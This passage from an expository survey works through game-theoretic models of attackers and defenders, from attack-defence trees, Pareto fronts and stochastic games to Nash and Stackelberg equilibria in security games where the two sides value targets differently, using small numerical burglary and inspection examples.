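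$$\text{ROI}=\frac{9000\times0.7-1500}{1500}=3.20,\qquad \text{ROA}=\frac{30000\times0.3-6000}{6000}=0.50.$$

The same calculation gives the other cells, again with the attacker's payoff first.

| | Company buys the door | Company buys the lock |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief breaks in by force** | (0.50, 3.20) | (6.50, −1.00) |
| **Thief uses keys** | (6.14, −1.00) | (4.45, 5.20) |

No cell is an equilibrium. If $p$ is the probability that the company buys the door, the thief is indifferent when

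$$0.50p+6.50(1-p)=6.14p+4.45(1-p),$$

which gives $p=205/769$, or about 27%. The company is indifferent when the thief uses force with probability 31/52, or about 60%. Bistarelli and colleagues also include cameras and a guard, but both cost more than they save, so the company buys neither.

Giving the attacker and defender separate returns doesn't necessarily create a new strategic problem. This two-by-two game passes Moulin and Vial's test with $u=1040$ and $v=769$, so it has the same equilibrium as some zero-sum game.

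Whether payoffs are measured as returns or in money matters more. The lock has the higher return, 5.20 against 3.20, but it saves only €1,560 after its cost, while the door saves €4,800. Dividing each cell by a different cost changes the players' preferences, which dividing every cell by the same number would not do. Bistarelli and colleagues therefore get a different equilibrium when they stop dividing by costs and let each side combine actions. The middle row of the next table shows the result when only the division by costs is dropped.

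| Payoffs | Allowed choices | Thief uses force | Thief uses keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | One action each | 60% | 40% |
| Euros | One action each | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Euros | Any combination | 24% | 76% |

In the last version, the company always buys the lock and adds the door with probability 16/55. A thief gains nothing by trying both ways in.

The meaning of the payoffs in euros also depends on the reference outcome. The company's payoff is zero when a thief attacks an unprotected server. Forced entry against the security door gives (3,000, 4,800), where the 4,800 is the amount the door saves the company. Both payoffs are positive, but the company is €4,200 worse off than if there had been no attack. Measuring its payoffs from no attack instead means subtracting an amount that depends only on the thief's action, so the equilibrium stays the same.

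$L$ is calculated on the assumption that each attack happens once every ten years. This weakness does affect the equilibrium, because in a game the thief's choice should determine how often attacks happen. A single forced entry costs the company €90,000, and against that loss even the guard, who costs €12,000 and halves the risk, is worth hiring. Bistarelli and colleagues mention leaving out the frequency as an option.

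### Pareto fronts

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, by Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg of the University of Twente, describes a method that needs only the cost of each step, so an analyst can use it without knowing what the target is worth to the attacker. The defender chooses countermeasures first, then the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works. The defender wants to spend little and to make that attack expensive.

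A Pareto front lists the best available combinations of these two aims. It excludes a defence if another costs no more, makes the attack at least as expensive, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. In the earlier Pareto comparison between outcomes, an improvement harms neither player, whereas here a higher cost for the attacker counts as an improvement.

Told as a burglary, the paper's small example has two ways into a building. The window costs the burglar 5 and the door costs 10. The owner can block the window with bars for 4 and the door with a lock for 8. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and writes each result as (attack cost, defence cost):

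1. The window gives (5, 0) without bars and (∞, 4) with them, where ∞ means that no attack works.
2. The door gives (10, 0) without the lock and (∞, 8) with it.
3. At the "or" above them, the burglar needs only one way in. We combine every window result with every door result, taking the lower attack cost and adding the defence costs.
4. We discard any combination that another one beats.

| Defence | Attack cost | Defence cost | On the front? |
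|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Bars | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Lock | 5 | 8 | No: doing nothing is as good and costs less |
| Bars and lock | ∞ | 12 | Yes |

Attack costs also add up at an "and" node, because the attacker needs every part. The method works for other measures too, such as time, skill or probability, and the two sides may use different ones. Discarding poor combinations early keeps the lists short in most trees, but Copae and colleagues construct a tree with $n$ countermeasures in which all $2^n$ combinations belong on the front, so ten countermeasures would give 1,024 entries.

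The front shows what each budget can buy, but not what either side will do. To predict that, we also need to know what the burglar gains from a successful attack and what the owner loses. Suppose the owner chooses first and the burglar stays away if an attack would cost more than it brings in. The same front then leads to three different results.

| Burglar's gain | Owner's loss | Owner's best defence | Payoffs (attacker, defender) |
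|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | Bars | (0, −4) |
| 15 | 20 | Bars and lock | (0, −12) |
| 15 | 10 | None | (10, −10) |

If the burglar stands to gain 7, the bars are a sufficient deterrent even though the door can still be attacked, because using the door costs 10. The bars alone would be a waste of money if the gain were 15. An analyst who doesn't know these amounts can still use the front to rule out buying the lock alone.

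### Why shared steps break the calculation

The bottom-up method assumes that every step belongs to only one branch. Copae and colleagues test it on a scenario from Kordy and Wideł in which a thief can take money through a cash machine or online banking. For online banking, the thief needs a username and a password, and one phishing message can obtain both. The bottom-up method adds the costs of the username and password branches, so it counts the cost of phishing twice.

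*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) describes an interpretation of trees under which this is correct, because the attacker repeats a shared step for each branch that uses it. That may suit a step such as forcing a door, if the attacker has to force several doors, but not phishing when one message is enough.

| | No defence | Intermediate defence | Strongest useful defence |
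|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing counted twice** | (90, 0) | (150, 30) | (165, 50) |
| **Phishing counted once** | (80, 0) | (90, 20) | (140, 50) |

Counting phishing twice overstates the cost of the cheapest attack by 10 with no defence and by 25 with a defence budget of 50. It would also lead a bank with a budget of 20 to conclude that it could buy nothing useful, although it could raise the cost of the cheapest attack from 80 to 90. Kordy and Wideł had calculated only the cheapest attack that the defender cannot prevent, which corresponds to the last point on each front.

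Copae and colleagues handle shared steps with a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that branches on one step at a time and ends in success or failure. All the defences come before any of the attacks, because the attacker can see the defences. The algorithm works backwards from the ends. At an attack step, it compares the cost with and without the step and keeps the lower. At a defence, it keeps the results with and without the defence, adds the defence's cost to the results that use it, and discards any result that another beats. No route through the diagram includes the same step twice, so each step counts once.

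This accuracy takes time. On randomly generated trees with 300 to 325 nodes, the bottom-up method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams took about 1,000 seconds. Checking every attack against every defence was sometimes faster than the diagrams on small trees, but it was usually slower, and took close to 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. Copae (2024), in a thesis also titled *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, had also tried integer linear programming, and found that decision diagrams were the most efficient method for trees with shared steps.

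### Trees as games of chance

In the Pareto calculation, every step is certain to succeed and the defender chooses only once. *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios* (Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, 2016) allows steps to fail and lets both sides react to earlier events. It translates a tree into a stochastic game, in which chance and the players' choices determine what happens next.

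The method first divides the tree into phases that must happen in order. In each phase, the defender chooses which steps to attempt, the attacker sees that choice and responds, and chance decides whether the phase succeeds. The players know the results of earlier phases before they choose again. In the main example, an attacker tries to infect a computer.

| Phase | Attacker's steps | Defender's steps | Chance that the attacker gets through |
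|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the virus | E-mail: cost 20, works 20% of the time; USB stick: cost 80, works 60% | None | 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 with both |
| Survive a scan | None | Anti-virus: cost 70, works 70% | 0.30 |
| Run the file | Run it: cost 50, works 75% | Restore registry: cost 65, works 85% | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |

If both sides use every step, the attack succeeds with probability 0.68 × 0.30 × 0.1125, or about 0.023. Aslanyan and colleagues obtain this figure with PRISM-games, a model checker (a program that tests a stated property by examining every state of a model). PRISM-games can also find the strategy that achieves the best result.

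The figure is the most the attacker can guarantee against any defence, so it is the value of a zero-sum game in which the attacker succeeds with probability $p$ and the defender with probability $1-p$. Other queries add a limit on the attacker's spending, for example by checking whether some strategy succeeds at least 0.5% of the time at an average cost of no more than 500, whatever the defender does. The two sides have separate costs, but the defender doesn't weigh its own costs against the damage.

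The answers therefore show what an attacker could achieve, but not whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose the defender always uses both countermeasures. An attacker who sends only the e-mail, and runs the file only if it survives the scan, spends 23 on average and succeeds with probability 0.00675. The attacker profits on average only if success is worth more than about 3,400. Using the USB stick, alone or with the e-mail, raises the chance of success but is profitable only against an even more valuable target. An attacker who would gain 1,000 from success does better not to attack.

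Aslanyan and colleagues also analyse a break-in at a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags. The resulting game has 1,072 states, and the attacker can succeed with probability 0.41. They set all the defender's costs to zero in this example, so it doesn't test how a defender would balance cost against protection.

Later tools automate similar translations. *QuADTool* (2024) exports trees to PRISM as turn-based stochastic games. *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata* (Fedorov, 2025) describes a program that generates PRISM code from trees with costs, including trees with shared steps.

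### Model checkers that find equilibria

A model checker can predict behaviour by giving each player a separate objective and searching for an equilibrium. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) introduced a way to do this for games in which players choose simultaneously. For example, an analyst could have the attacker maximise its expected profit while the defender minimises its total losses.

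The calculation extends backward induction. For each state, the program builds a payoff table from the values of the states that could follow, finds an equilibrium of that table, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the state's values. If play can continue indefinitely, the program repeats these updates until the values converge.

A table may have several equilibria, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) offers two rules, which choose either the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the one with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. The paper also adds correlated equilibria, in which a random signal coordinates the players, as Moulin and Vial's mediator does, and no player gains by ignoring the signal. Linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium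 with the highest total payoff, often much faster than the corresponding Nash equilibrium can be found. In one set of two-player games with ten actions each, this took 0.07 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the Nash equilibrium.

Neither rule is a natural choice for opponents. Suppose an attacker and a defender get (3, 1) if both choose their first option, (1, 2) if both choose their second, and (0, 0) otherwise. The highest total is at (3, 1). Tripling the defender's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, but it moves the highest total from the first outcome, now (3, 3), to the second, now (1, 6). With the original payoffs, choosing the smallest difference selects the mixed equilibrium, where the players average 3/4 and 2/3, although both would prefer either of the other equilibria. A correlated equilibrium has the further difficulty that both sides must trust the same source of signals.

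Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a zero-sum objective as natural when the attacker and defender care only about the probability of a successful attack. They apply their equilibrium methods to network users, investors and contributors to a public good, not to attack-defence trees.

Security analysts rarely know exact probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to cases where each probability lies within a known range. The method searches for pairs of strategies that remain an equilibrium for all probabilities in these ranges. Among those pairs, it selects the one with the highest total payoff in the worst case. Such a pair may not exist, because strategies that form an equilibrium under some probabilities may not do so under others.

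The equilibrium calculations are also harder. Within two hours, He and Parker could solve zero-sum games with more than 2 million states, but non-zero-sum games with only up to about 400,000. One of their security benchmarks, a radio user facing a jammer, is zero-sum. For an attack-defence tree, the payoffs may be a bigger obstacle than the computation, since an equilibrium depends on the attacker's gains as well as its costs.

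### Trees in which both sides can succeed or fail

No paper posted on arXiv in 2025 or 2026 appears to put (1, 1) or (0, 0) outcomes into an attack-defence tree. The Twente method gives each side separate costs but keeps a single true-or-false value at the top of the tree. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) gives each side its own rewards, but models a network with decoy computers instead of a tree.

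The existing tools could represent these outcomes. In the burglary, we could mark each final state with two values, one for each side's goal, and a model checker could treat them as separate objectives.

The result would depend on how the program chose between equilibria. When the drill can't open the safe, all three outcomes are subgame-perfect, because the defender is indifferent about selling. Choosing the highest total payoff selects the sale, at (1, 1), whereas secure equilibrium selects the break-in, at (0, 0). An analyst who used the highest-total rule to check a security design would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that an indifferent opponent will choose what is better for the other side.

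## Nash equilibrium when attacker and defender value targets differently

In security games, the two sides may value targets quite differently, but the equilibria are interchangeable, as in zero-sum games, so choosing between them is rarely a problem. Korzhyk and colleagues proved this using a zero-sum game, and their method works even for games that fail Moulin and Vial's test.

### Four payoffs for each target

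In the basic model, the attacker strikes one target and the defender has too few guards to cover every target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard covers it, so each target $i$ has four payoffs.

| | Guard covers target $i$ | No guard at target $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff** | $A_i^c$ | $A_i^u$ |
| **Defender's payoff** | $D_i^c$ | $D_i^u$ |

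As in the earlier security games, coverage always hurts the attacker and helps the defender:

$$\Delta A_i=A_i^u-A_i^c>0,\qquad \Delta D_i=D_i^c-D_i^u>0.$$

These conditions only compare attacks on the same target when it is covered and when it isn't, so they don't restrict how a player ranks different targets or how an attack compares with no attack. An attack that the guards stop can therefore still damage both sides. Korzhyk and colleagues cite Vicki Bier's observation that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack and a target's propaganda value, while the defender may care little about either. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) adds a dummy target to represent the attacker's option not to attack.

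Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability that the attacker strikes target $i$, and $\delta_i$ the probability that a guard covers it. The average payoffs are

$$U_A=\sum_i\alpha_i\left[\delta_iA_i^c+(1-\delta_i)A_i^u\right],$$

$$U_D=\sum_i\alpha_i\left[\delta_iD_i^c+(1-\delta_i)D_i^u\right].$$

Only the coverage of each target matters, not which targets the guards cover together. A defender who covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half has coverage (1/2, 1, 1/2).

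### Turning the game into a zero-sum game

Korzhyk and colleagues keep the attacker's payoffs and replace the defender's with their negatives, so the defender now gets $-A_i^c$ or $-A_i^u$. This discards everything the defender cares about. To compensate, they rescale the attack probabilities:

$$\bar\alpha_i=k\,\alpha_i\frac{\Delta D_i}{\Delta A_i},$$

where the positive number $k$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Their central result is that $\alpha$ and $\delta$ form a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when $\bar\alpha$ and $\delta$ form one of the zero-sum game.

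To prove it, we check that neither player gains a reason to change strategy. Suppose the defender compares the coverage $\delta$ with some alternative $\delta'$. In the original game, the difference in its payoff is

$$\sum_i\alpha_i(\delta_i-\delta_i')\Delta D_i.$$

In the zero-sum game, coverage of target $i$ is worth $\Delta A_i$ to the defender instead of $\Delta D_i$, but the attack probabilities have changed too. The difference becomes

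$$\sum_i\bar\alpha_i(\delta_i-\delta_i')\Delta A_i
=k\sum_i\alpha_i(\delta_i-\delta_i')\Delta D_i.$$

This is the old difference multiplied by a positive number, so the defender prefers the same coverage in both games.

The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games. An attack plan is a best reply to $\delta$ if it puts all its probability on the targets with the highest attacker payoff given $\delta$. Rescaling changes how often the attacker strikes each of these targets but never adds or removes a target, so the plan remains a best reply. The converse follows by the same argument, because we can undo the rescaling.

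Unlike in Moulin and Vial's equivalence, only the defender keeps the same equilibrium strategies.

### What the correspondence implies

In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are its minimax strategies, which depend only on the attacker's payoffs. Those payoffs are the same in both games, so the defender's Nash strategies in the original game are exactly its minimax strategies, even if its own payoffs are very different from the negatives of the attacker's.

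The attacker's payoff is therefore the same in every equilibrium, because the attacker's best reply to any of the defender's minimax strategies yields the same payoff.

Equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. To show this, we can convert both equilibria to the zero-sum game, swap the strategies there, and convert back.

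The defender's payoff can still vary, as an example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows.

| | Defender covers 1 | Defender covers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker strikes 1** | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| **Attacker strikes 2** | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

The defender's only equilibrium strategy is to cover target 1, which leaves the attacker with a payoff of 1 from either target. In one equilibrium, the attacker always strikes target 1 and the defender gets 1. In another, the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 2/3 and target 2 with probability 1/3. The defender then gets 2/3 from covering either target, so it has no reason to move the guard.

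Every payoff between these two is also possible, since the attacker can strike target 1 with any probability from 2/3 to 1. Xu proves that in all security games, every value between the defender's best and worst equilibrium payoffs is also an equilibrium payoff. The defender can do nothing about this variation, because its best choice is the same in all these equilibria.

### Solving the three-target game

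The method also solves the game that needed three exchange rates. In that game, the defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded target, and the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, respectively. All other payoffs are 0.

The targets are identical to the attacker, so the minimax strategy covers each with probability 1/3 and limits the attacker's expected payoff to 2/3. Any other coverage would leave some target with less than 1/3, and the attacker would strike there.

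To find the attack probabilities, we solve the zero-sum game, where the attacker also chooses each target with probability 1/3, and then undo the rescaling by dividing by the defender's rewards. The results are in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium (minimax) coverage** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Equilibrium attack probability** | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
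| **Maximin coverage** | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |

With these attack probabilities, guarding any target gives the defender an expected payoff of 6/11 (1 × 6/11, 2 × 3/11 or 3 × 2/11). The equilibrium payoffs are therefore 2/3 for the attacker and 6/11 for the defender. The zero-sum game gives the correct coverage, but it puts the defender's payoff at −2/3 instead of 6/11.

The defender's maximin strategy uses the same three fractions as the attacker's strategy, because it also has to make the products with 1, 2 and 3 equal. It guarantees the defender an average of 6/11 whatever the attacker does, which the equilibrium coverage does not. Against the equilibrium coverage, the attacker gets 2/3 from every target, so it loses nothing by always striking target 1, but the defender would then average only 1/3. If the attacker always struck target 3, the defender would average 1.

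### Why the attacker's values determine the coverage

The defender spreads its guard evenly, although catching the attacker at target 3 is worth three times as much as at target 1. As in the inspection game, each side's equilibrium probabilities keep the *other* side indifferent, so the defender's coverage has to balance the attacker's gains instead of its own.

Suppose the defender's reward for catching the attacker at target 1 rises from 1 to 12. The equilibrium coverage remains 1/3 at each target. The attack probabilities change to 1/11 for target 1, 6/11 for target 2 and 4/11 for target 3, so the attacker now mostly avoids target 1.

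Korzhyk and colleagues give general formulas for games in which any guard can cover any one target. Let $v$ be the attacker's minimax payoff, and suppose that it doesn't exactly equal any of the attacker's covered or uncovered payoffs. For every target with $A_i^u>v$,

$$\delta_i=\frac{A_i^u-v}{\Delta A_i},\qquad
\alpha_i=\frac{1/\Delta D_i}{\sum_j 1/\Delta D_j},$$

where the sum runs over the same targets. The attacker never strikes the others and the defender never guards them. The defender's payoffs don't appear in the formula for coverage at all.

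A defender who misjudges how much it values a target will still choose the right coverage, but it may choose wrongly if it misjudges the attacker's values. The attacker must know the defender's payoffs to find its equilibrium probabilities, and Korzhyk and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming such knowledge in practice.

A defender that ignores the attacker's values altogether can suffer avoidable losses. In another of their examples, the defender loses 1 if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is attacked while guarded. For target 2, the losses are 3 and 2. A maximin defender guards target 2, which limits its worst-case loss to 2. But the attacker gets at least 2 from target 1 and at most 1 from target 2, so it always attacks target 1 and the defender loses 1. In equilibrium, the defender guards target 1 and loses nothing.

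### Finding an equilibrium

A security game's payoff table can be too large to write out. With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion ways to place the guards. For general two-player games, finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when the full table is available. This means that a fast method would also give fast methods for a whole class of problems that computer scientists generally believe have none.

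The zero-sum correspondence removes that difficulty, leaving the defender's best-response problem. If the attacker strikes target $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, guarding it is worth $\alpha_i\Delta D_i$, and the defender needs the feasible placement of guards with the highest total value. Xu proves that a polynomial-time method for this problem gives a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

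The linear program for the attacker's side of the zero-sum game has only one probability for each target, but a separate constraint for every possible placement of guards. An algorithm can avoid checking trillions of constraints by finding the guard placement that is the defender's best response to the current attack probabilities. If that placement satisfies its constraint, so do all the others.

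How hard the best-response problem is depends on what the guards can do.

| Defender's resources | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard can cover any one target | Pick the targets with the highest values | Easy |
| Each guard can cover one target from its own list | Match guards to targets | Polynomial time |
| Each air marshal covers a round trip of two flights | Pick the best set of pairs | Polynomial time |
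| Each air marshal may cover three flights | Pick the best set of groups | NP-hard |

Xu also shows that a method that quickly solved every security game with a given set of possible placements would also solve the best-response problem for those placements. Individual games can still be easier than the best-response problem. Suppose every pair of points in a network is joined by a line, and a guard at a point protects every line that meets it. If the lines have different values, finding the best points to guard is NP-hard. But if all lines are equally valuable, the defender should choose the points at random, by symmetry.

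Finding the equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender is no harder than finding any other, whereas in general two-player games finding the best one for a given player is NP-hard. Because the equilibria are interchangeable, we can fix one equilibrium coverage and vary only the attack probabilities, which makes the defender's payoff a simple weighted sum of those probabilities.

### When the attacker can strike several targets

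Suppose the attacker can strike two of the three targets at once, and each player adds up its payoffs from the targets struck. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, call such payoffs additive. The attack probabilities must now add up to 2, but none can exceed 1.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that if we can double the old attack probabilities without any of them exceeding 1, the old coverage is still part of an equilibrium. In the three-target game we can't, because doubling 6/11 gives 12/11. In the new equilibrium, the attacker always strikes target 1, and strikes target 2 with probability 3/5 and target 3 with probability 2/5. The guard is worth 6/5 at target 2 or 3 but only 1 at target 1, so the defender divides it equally between targets 2 and 3.

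This coverage is no longer a minimax strategy because it allows the attacker 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, while covering each target with probability 1/3 would hold the attacker to 4/3. The earlier proof fails because a best reply now depends on more than which targets the attacker sometimes strikes. If one target is more attractive than the rest, the attacker has to strike it every time, and rescaling may change that.

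The defender may even abandon the target it most wants the attacker to avoid. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender loses 11 if one target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded, while a guard at either of two other targets prevents a loss of 3. When the attacker can strike twice, it always strikes the first target and the defender never guards it.

The attacker's payoff can also differ between equilibria. Suppose the attacker strikes two of three targets with these payoffs:

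| | Attacker's payoff without a guard | Attacker's payoff with a guard | Loss that a guard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Target 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker always strikes targets 1 and 2, and the defender's single guard prevents the same loss at either. The defender is therefore indifferent between guarding target 1, which gives the attacker a payoff of 9, and guarding target 2, which gives the attacker 8. Both choices are equilibrium strategies, but only guarding target 2 is minimax, because it gives the attacker the lower payoff.

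Equilibria are still interchangeable if any guard can cover any one target. Clanin and Bhattacharya use Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's result that, in any two equilibria of such a game, each target has either the same attack probability in both or the same coverage in both. So wherever coverage differs, the attack probability is the same. The defender's gain from switching from one coverage to the other is therefore the same in both equilibria. Since each coverage is a best reply in its own equilibrium, that gain must be zero. The same reasoning applies to the attacker.

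Equilibria also remain easy to compute in these games. Clanin and Bhattacharya sort the equilibria into seven types, according to which targets each side always, sometimes or never chooses, and their algorithm tests each type in turn.

### When targets are worth more together

Adding up payoffs is a poor approximation when targets depend on one another. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give the example of a 20-node network. They value it by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the results, so the intact network is worth 400.

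Removing either node 1 or node 2 leaves 19 connected nodes, worth 361, so the attacker gains 39. Removing both splits the network into two parts of nine nodes each, worth 81 + 81 = 162, so the attacker gains 238, about three times the sum of the separate gains (78). For nodes 3 and 4, the attacker gains slightly less from removing both (142) than the sum of the separate gains (150).

| | Sum of separate values | True joint value |
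|---|---|---|
| **Nodes 1 and 2** | 78 | 238 |
| **Nodes 3 and 4** | 150 | 142 |
| **Probability of defending nodes 1 and 2** | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| **Probability of defending nodes 3 and 4** | 0.66 | 0.37 |

A defender who added the separate values would concentrate on the wrong pair. Because this game is zero-sum, the mistake does not come from the players valuing targets differently.

Wang and Shroff prove that security games with non-additive payoffs are NP-hard in general, because the value of guarding one target can depend on where the other guards are. They also identify easier cases, such as a zero-sum game on a tree-shaped network in which the defender can protect any number of nodes but loses some payoff for each one.

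If the players also value targets differently, the zero-sum method has a further problem because it rescales each attack probability by a single ratio, $\Delta D_i/\Delta A_i$, and without additive payoffs a target may have no fixed ratio. Wang and Shroff left open how to compute Nash equilibria of these games.

Clanin and Bhattacharya suggest replacing a non-additive game with the nearest additive one, found by a least-squares fit to the payoffs. They tested this on a zero-sum game in which the attacker and the defender each choose two lines of a small power grid. The true value of the game was about 15.1. Adding up the damage from single-line failures gave 20.6, an error of 36%, while the nearest additive game gave 17.8, an error of 18%. They leave open the question of which games have known limits on this error.

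## Commitment and signalling by the defender

In security models that use Nash equilibrium, the attacker can't see how the defender spreads its guards. But an attacker may watch an airport for weeks and learn how often each terminal has a checkpoint, though not where the next one will be. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender (the leader) moves first by committing to a mixed strategy and the attacker (the follower) responds.

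Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker in such a game doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, because it only has to observe the coverage and pick its best target. The defender still needs to know the attacker's payoffs.

### Steering the attacker

In the game with two servers and one guard, the defender guards server A with probability 3/4, which makes both servers equally attractive to the attacker. The defender gains nothing by announcing this strategy if the game is zero-sum, but can benefit from announcing it if server A is worth 10 to the defender instead of 3.

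| | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's, if losing A costs 3 | Defender's, if losing A costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries A** | 0.75 | −0.75 | −2.5 |
| **Attacker tries B** | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

In the zero-sum version, two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are also equally bad for the defender, so the defender has no reason to steer the attacker towards either. In the non-zero-sum version, the defender would much rather be attacked at B than at A. It can announce that it will guard A slightly more than 3/4 of the time, and the attacker will then choose B. The defender loses about 0.75 on average, compared with 10/11 (about 0.91) in the Nash equilibrium.

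The factory inspector gains more from commitment. In the Nash equilibrium, the inspector's average payoff is −10/7. If the inspector instead announces an inspection rate just above 1/2, dumping costs the factory more than it saves on average, so the factory complies. The inspector then pays only for the inspections and gets about −1/2. The factory's payoff is 0 in both cases.

A heavier penalty also helps an inspector who announces a rate. If the factory's loss on detection rises from 5 to 10, the announced rate only has to exceed 1/3, so the inspector's payoff rises from about −1/2 to about −1/3. The same increase left the inspector's payoff unchanged when the players moved simultaneously.

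The inspector has to keep to the inspection rate it announces. Once the factory complies, each inspection wastes money, so an inspector who could secretly skip inspections would. A factory that expected this would start dumping again. The announcement therefore works only if the factory can check the inspection rate or has some other reason to believe the inspector.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives a general condition for such gains. If both players use all their actions in a Nash equilibrium and the game has no degenerate ties, the leader can do strictly better by committing to another strategy, unless its equilibrium strategy is also its maximin strategy. These two strategies are always the same in a zero-sum game, but they differ in the revised server game and the inspection game.

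### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

At an inspection rate of exactly 1/2, the factory is indifferent between dumping and complying. The inspector gets −1/2 if the factory complies and −7 if it dumps, so we need a rule for breaking the tie.

Let $R(\delta)$ be the set of the attacker's best replies when the defender commits to $\delta$, and let $U_D(i,\delta)$ be the defender's average payoff from reply $i$. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the defender solves

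$$\max_\delta\ \max_{i\in R(\delta)}U_D(i,\delta).$$

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker chooses the best reply that is worst for the defender, and the second "max" becomes a "min".

The weak Stackelberg equilibrium is more cautious, but it may not exist. An inspector who expects an indifferent opponent to choose the response that is worse for the inspector has to inspect more than half the time. The inspector's payoff is −0.51 at a rate of 0.51 and −0.501 at a rate of 0.501, and it keeps rising as the rate falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the payoff drops to −7, so no rate is best.

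Researchers therefore usually use the strong version, even though an attacker has no obvious reason to favour the defender. They argue that the defender can change its strategy slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the desired reply. This is true in the inspection game, because inspecting 50.1% of the time barely lowers the inspector's payoff.

Ties matter in practice because optimal defences tend to create them. A defender who overprotects one target wastes guards that could protect another, so an efficient plan often leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

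### Favourable ties that the defender cannot secure

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual justification can fail when each guard covers a fixed group of targets. In one of its examples, the defender has a single guard, who can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone, and the attacker must strike one of the four.

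| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| **3** | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

The defender wants to catch the attacker at target 2. If $q$ is the probability that the guard covers the first three targets, the attacker expects $1-2q$ from target 1, $2(1-2q)$ from target 2 and $3(1-2q)$ from target 3. All three are 0 when $q=1/2$, while target 4 gives −2. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium therefore has $q=1/2$ and an attack on target 2, which gives the defender a payoff of 50.

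No small change can make the attacker strictly prefer target 2. If $q$ is slightly below 1/2, target 3 is the most attractive of the group, and if $q$ is slightly above 1/2, target 1 is. The defender gets about 0 in either case, and the standard solution's strategy yields about 0 instead of the predicted 50. The best the defender can secure is about 8.8, by raising $q$ to just above 9/14, at which point the attacker switches to target 4.

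Guo and colleagues call this third solution an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, they first identify the targets that some defender strategy could make the attacker's only best choice. If two targets always look the same to the attacker, they treat the pair as one target and assume the attacker picks whichever is worse for the defender. This equilibrium always exists, and in their tests it took about as long to compute as the standard one.

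They also measured how often the standard solution goes wrong. They generated 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the standard solution predicted a higher payoff than its strategy could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games, and another strategy could guarantee more in 4% to 14%. These games had few possible patrols, each covering many targets, so the problem may be rarer where guards have more freedom. But an agency that relied on the predicted payoff could hire too few guards, even if it then deployed them as well as possible.

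### When commitment helps both sides

Commitment left the attacker's payoff essentially unchanged in the server and inspection games, but it can make the attacker better off. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender always prefers an attack on target 1, which might be a decoy that records the attacker's methods.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
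|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| **2** | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| **3 or 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the players move simultaneously. The attacker never strikes target 3 or 4, because it gets at most 1 from either and at least 2 from target 1. The defender therefore always guards targets 1 and 2. With both guarded, the attacker gets 3 from target 2 and only 2 from target 1, so it strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2.

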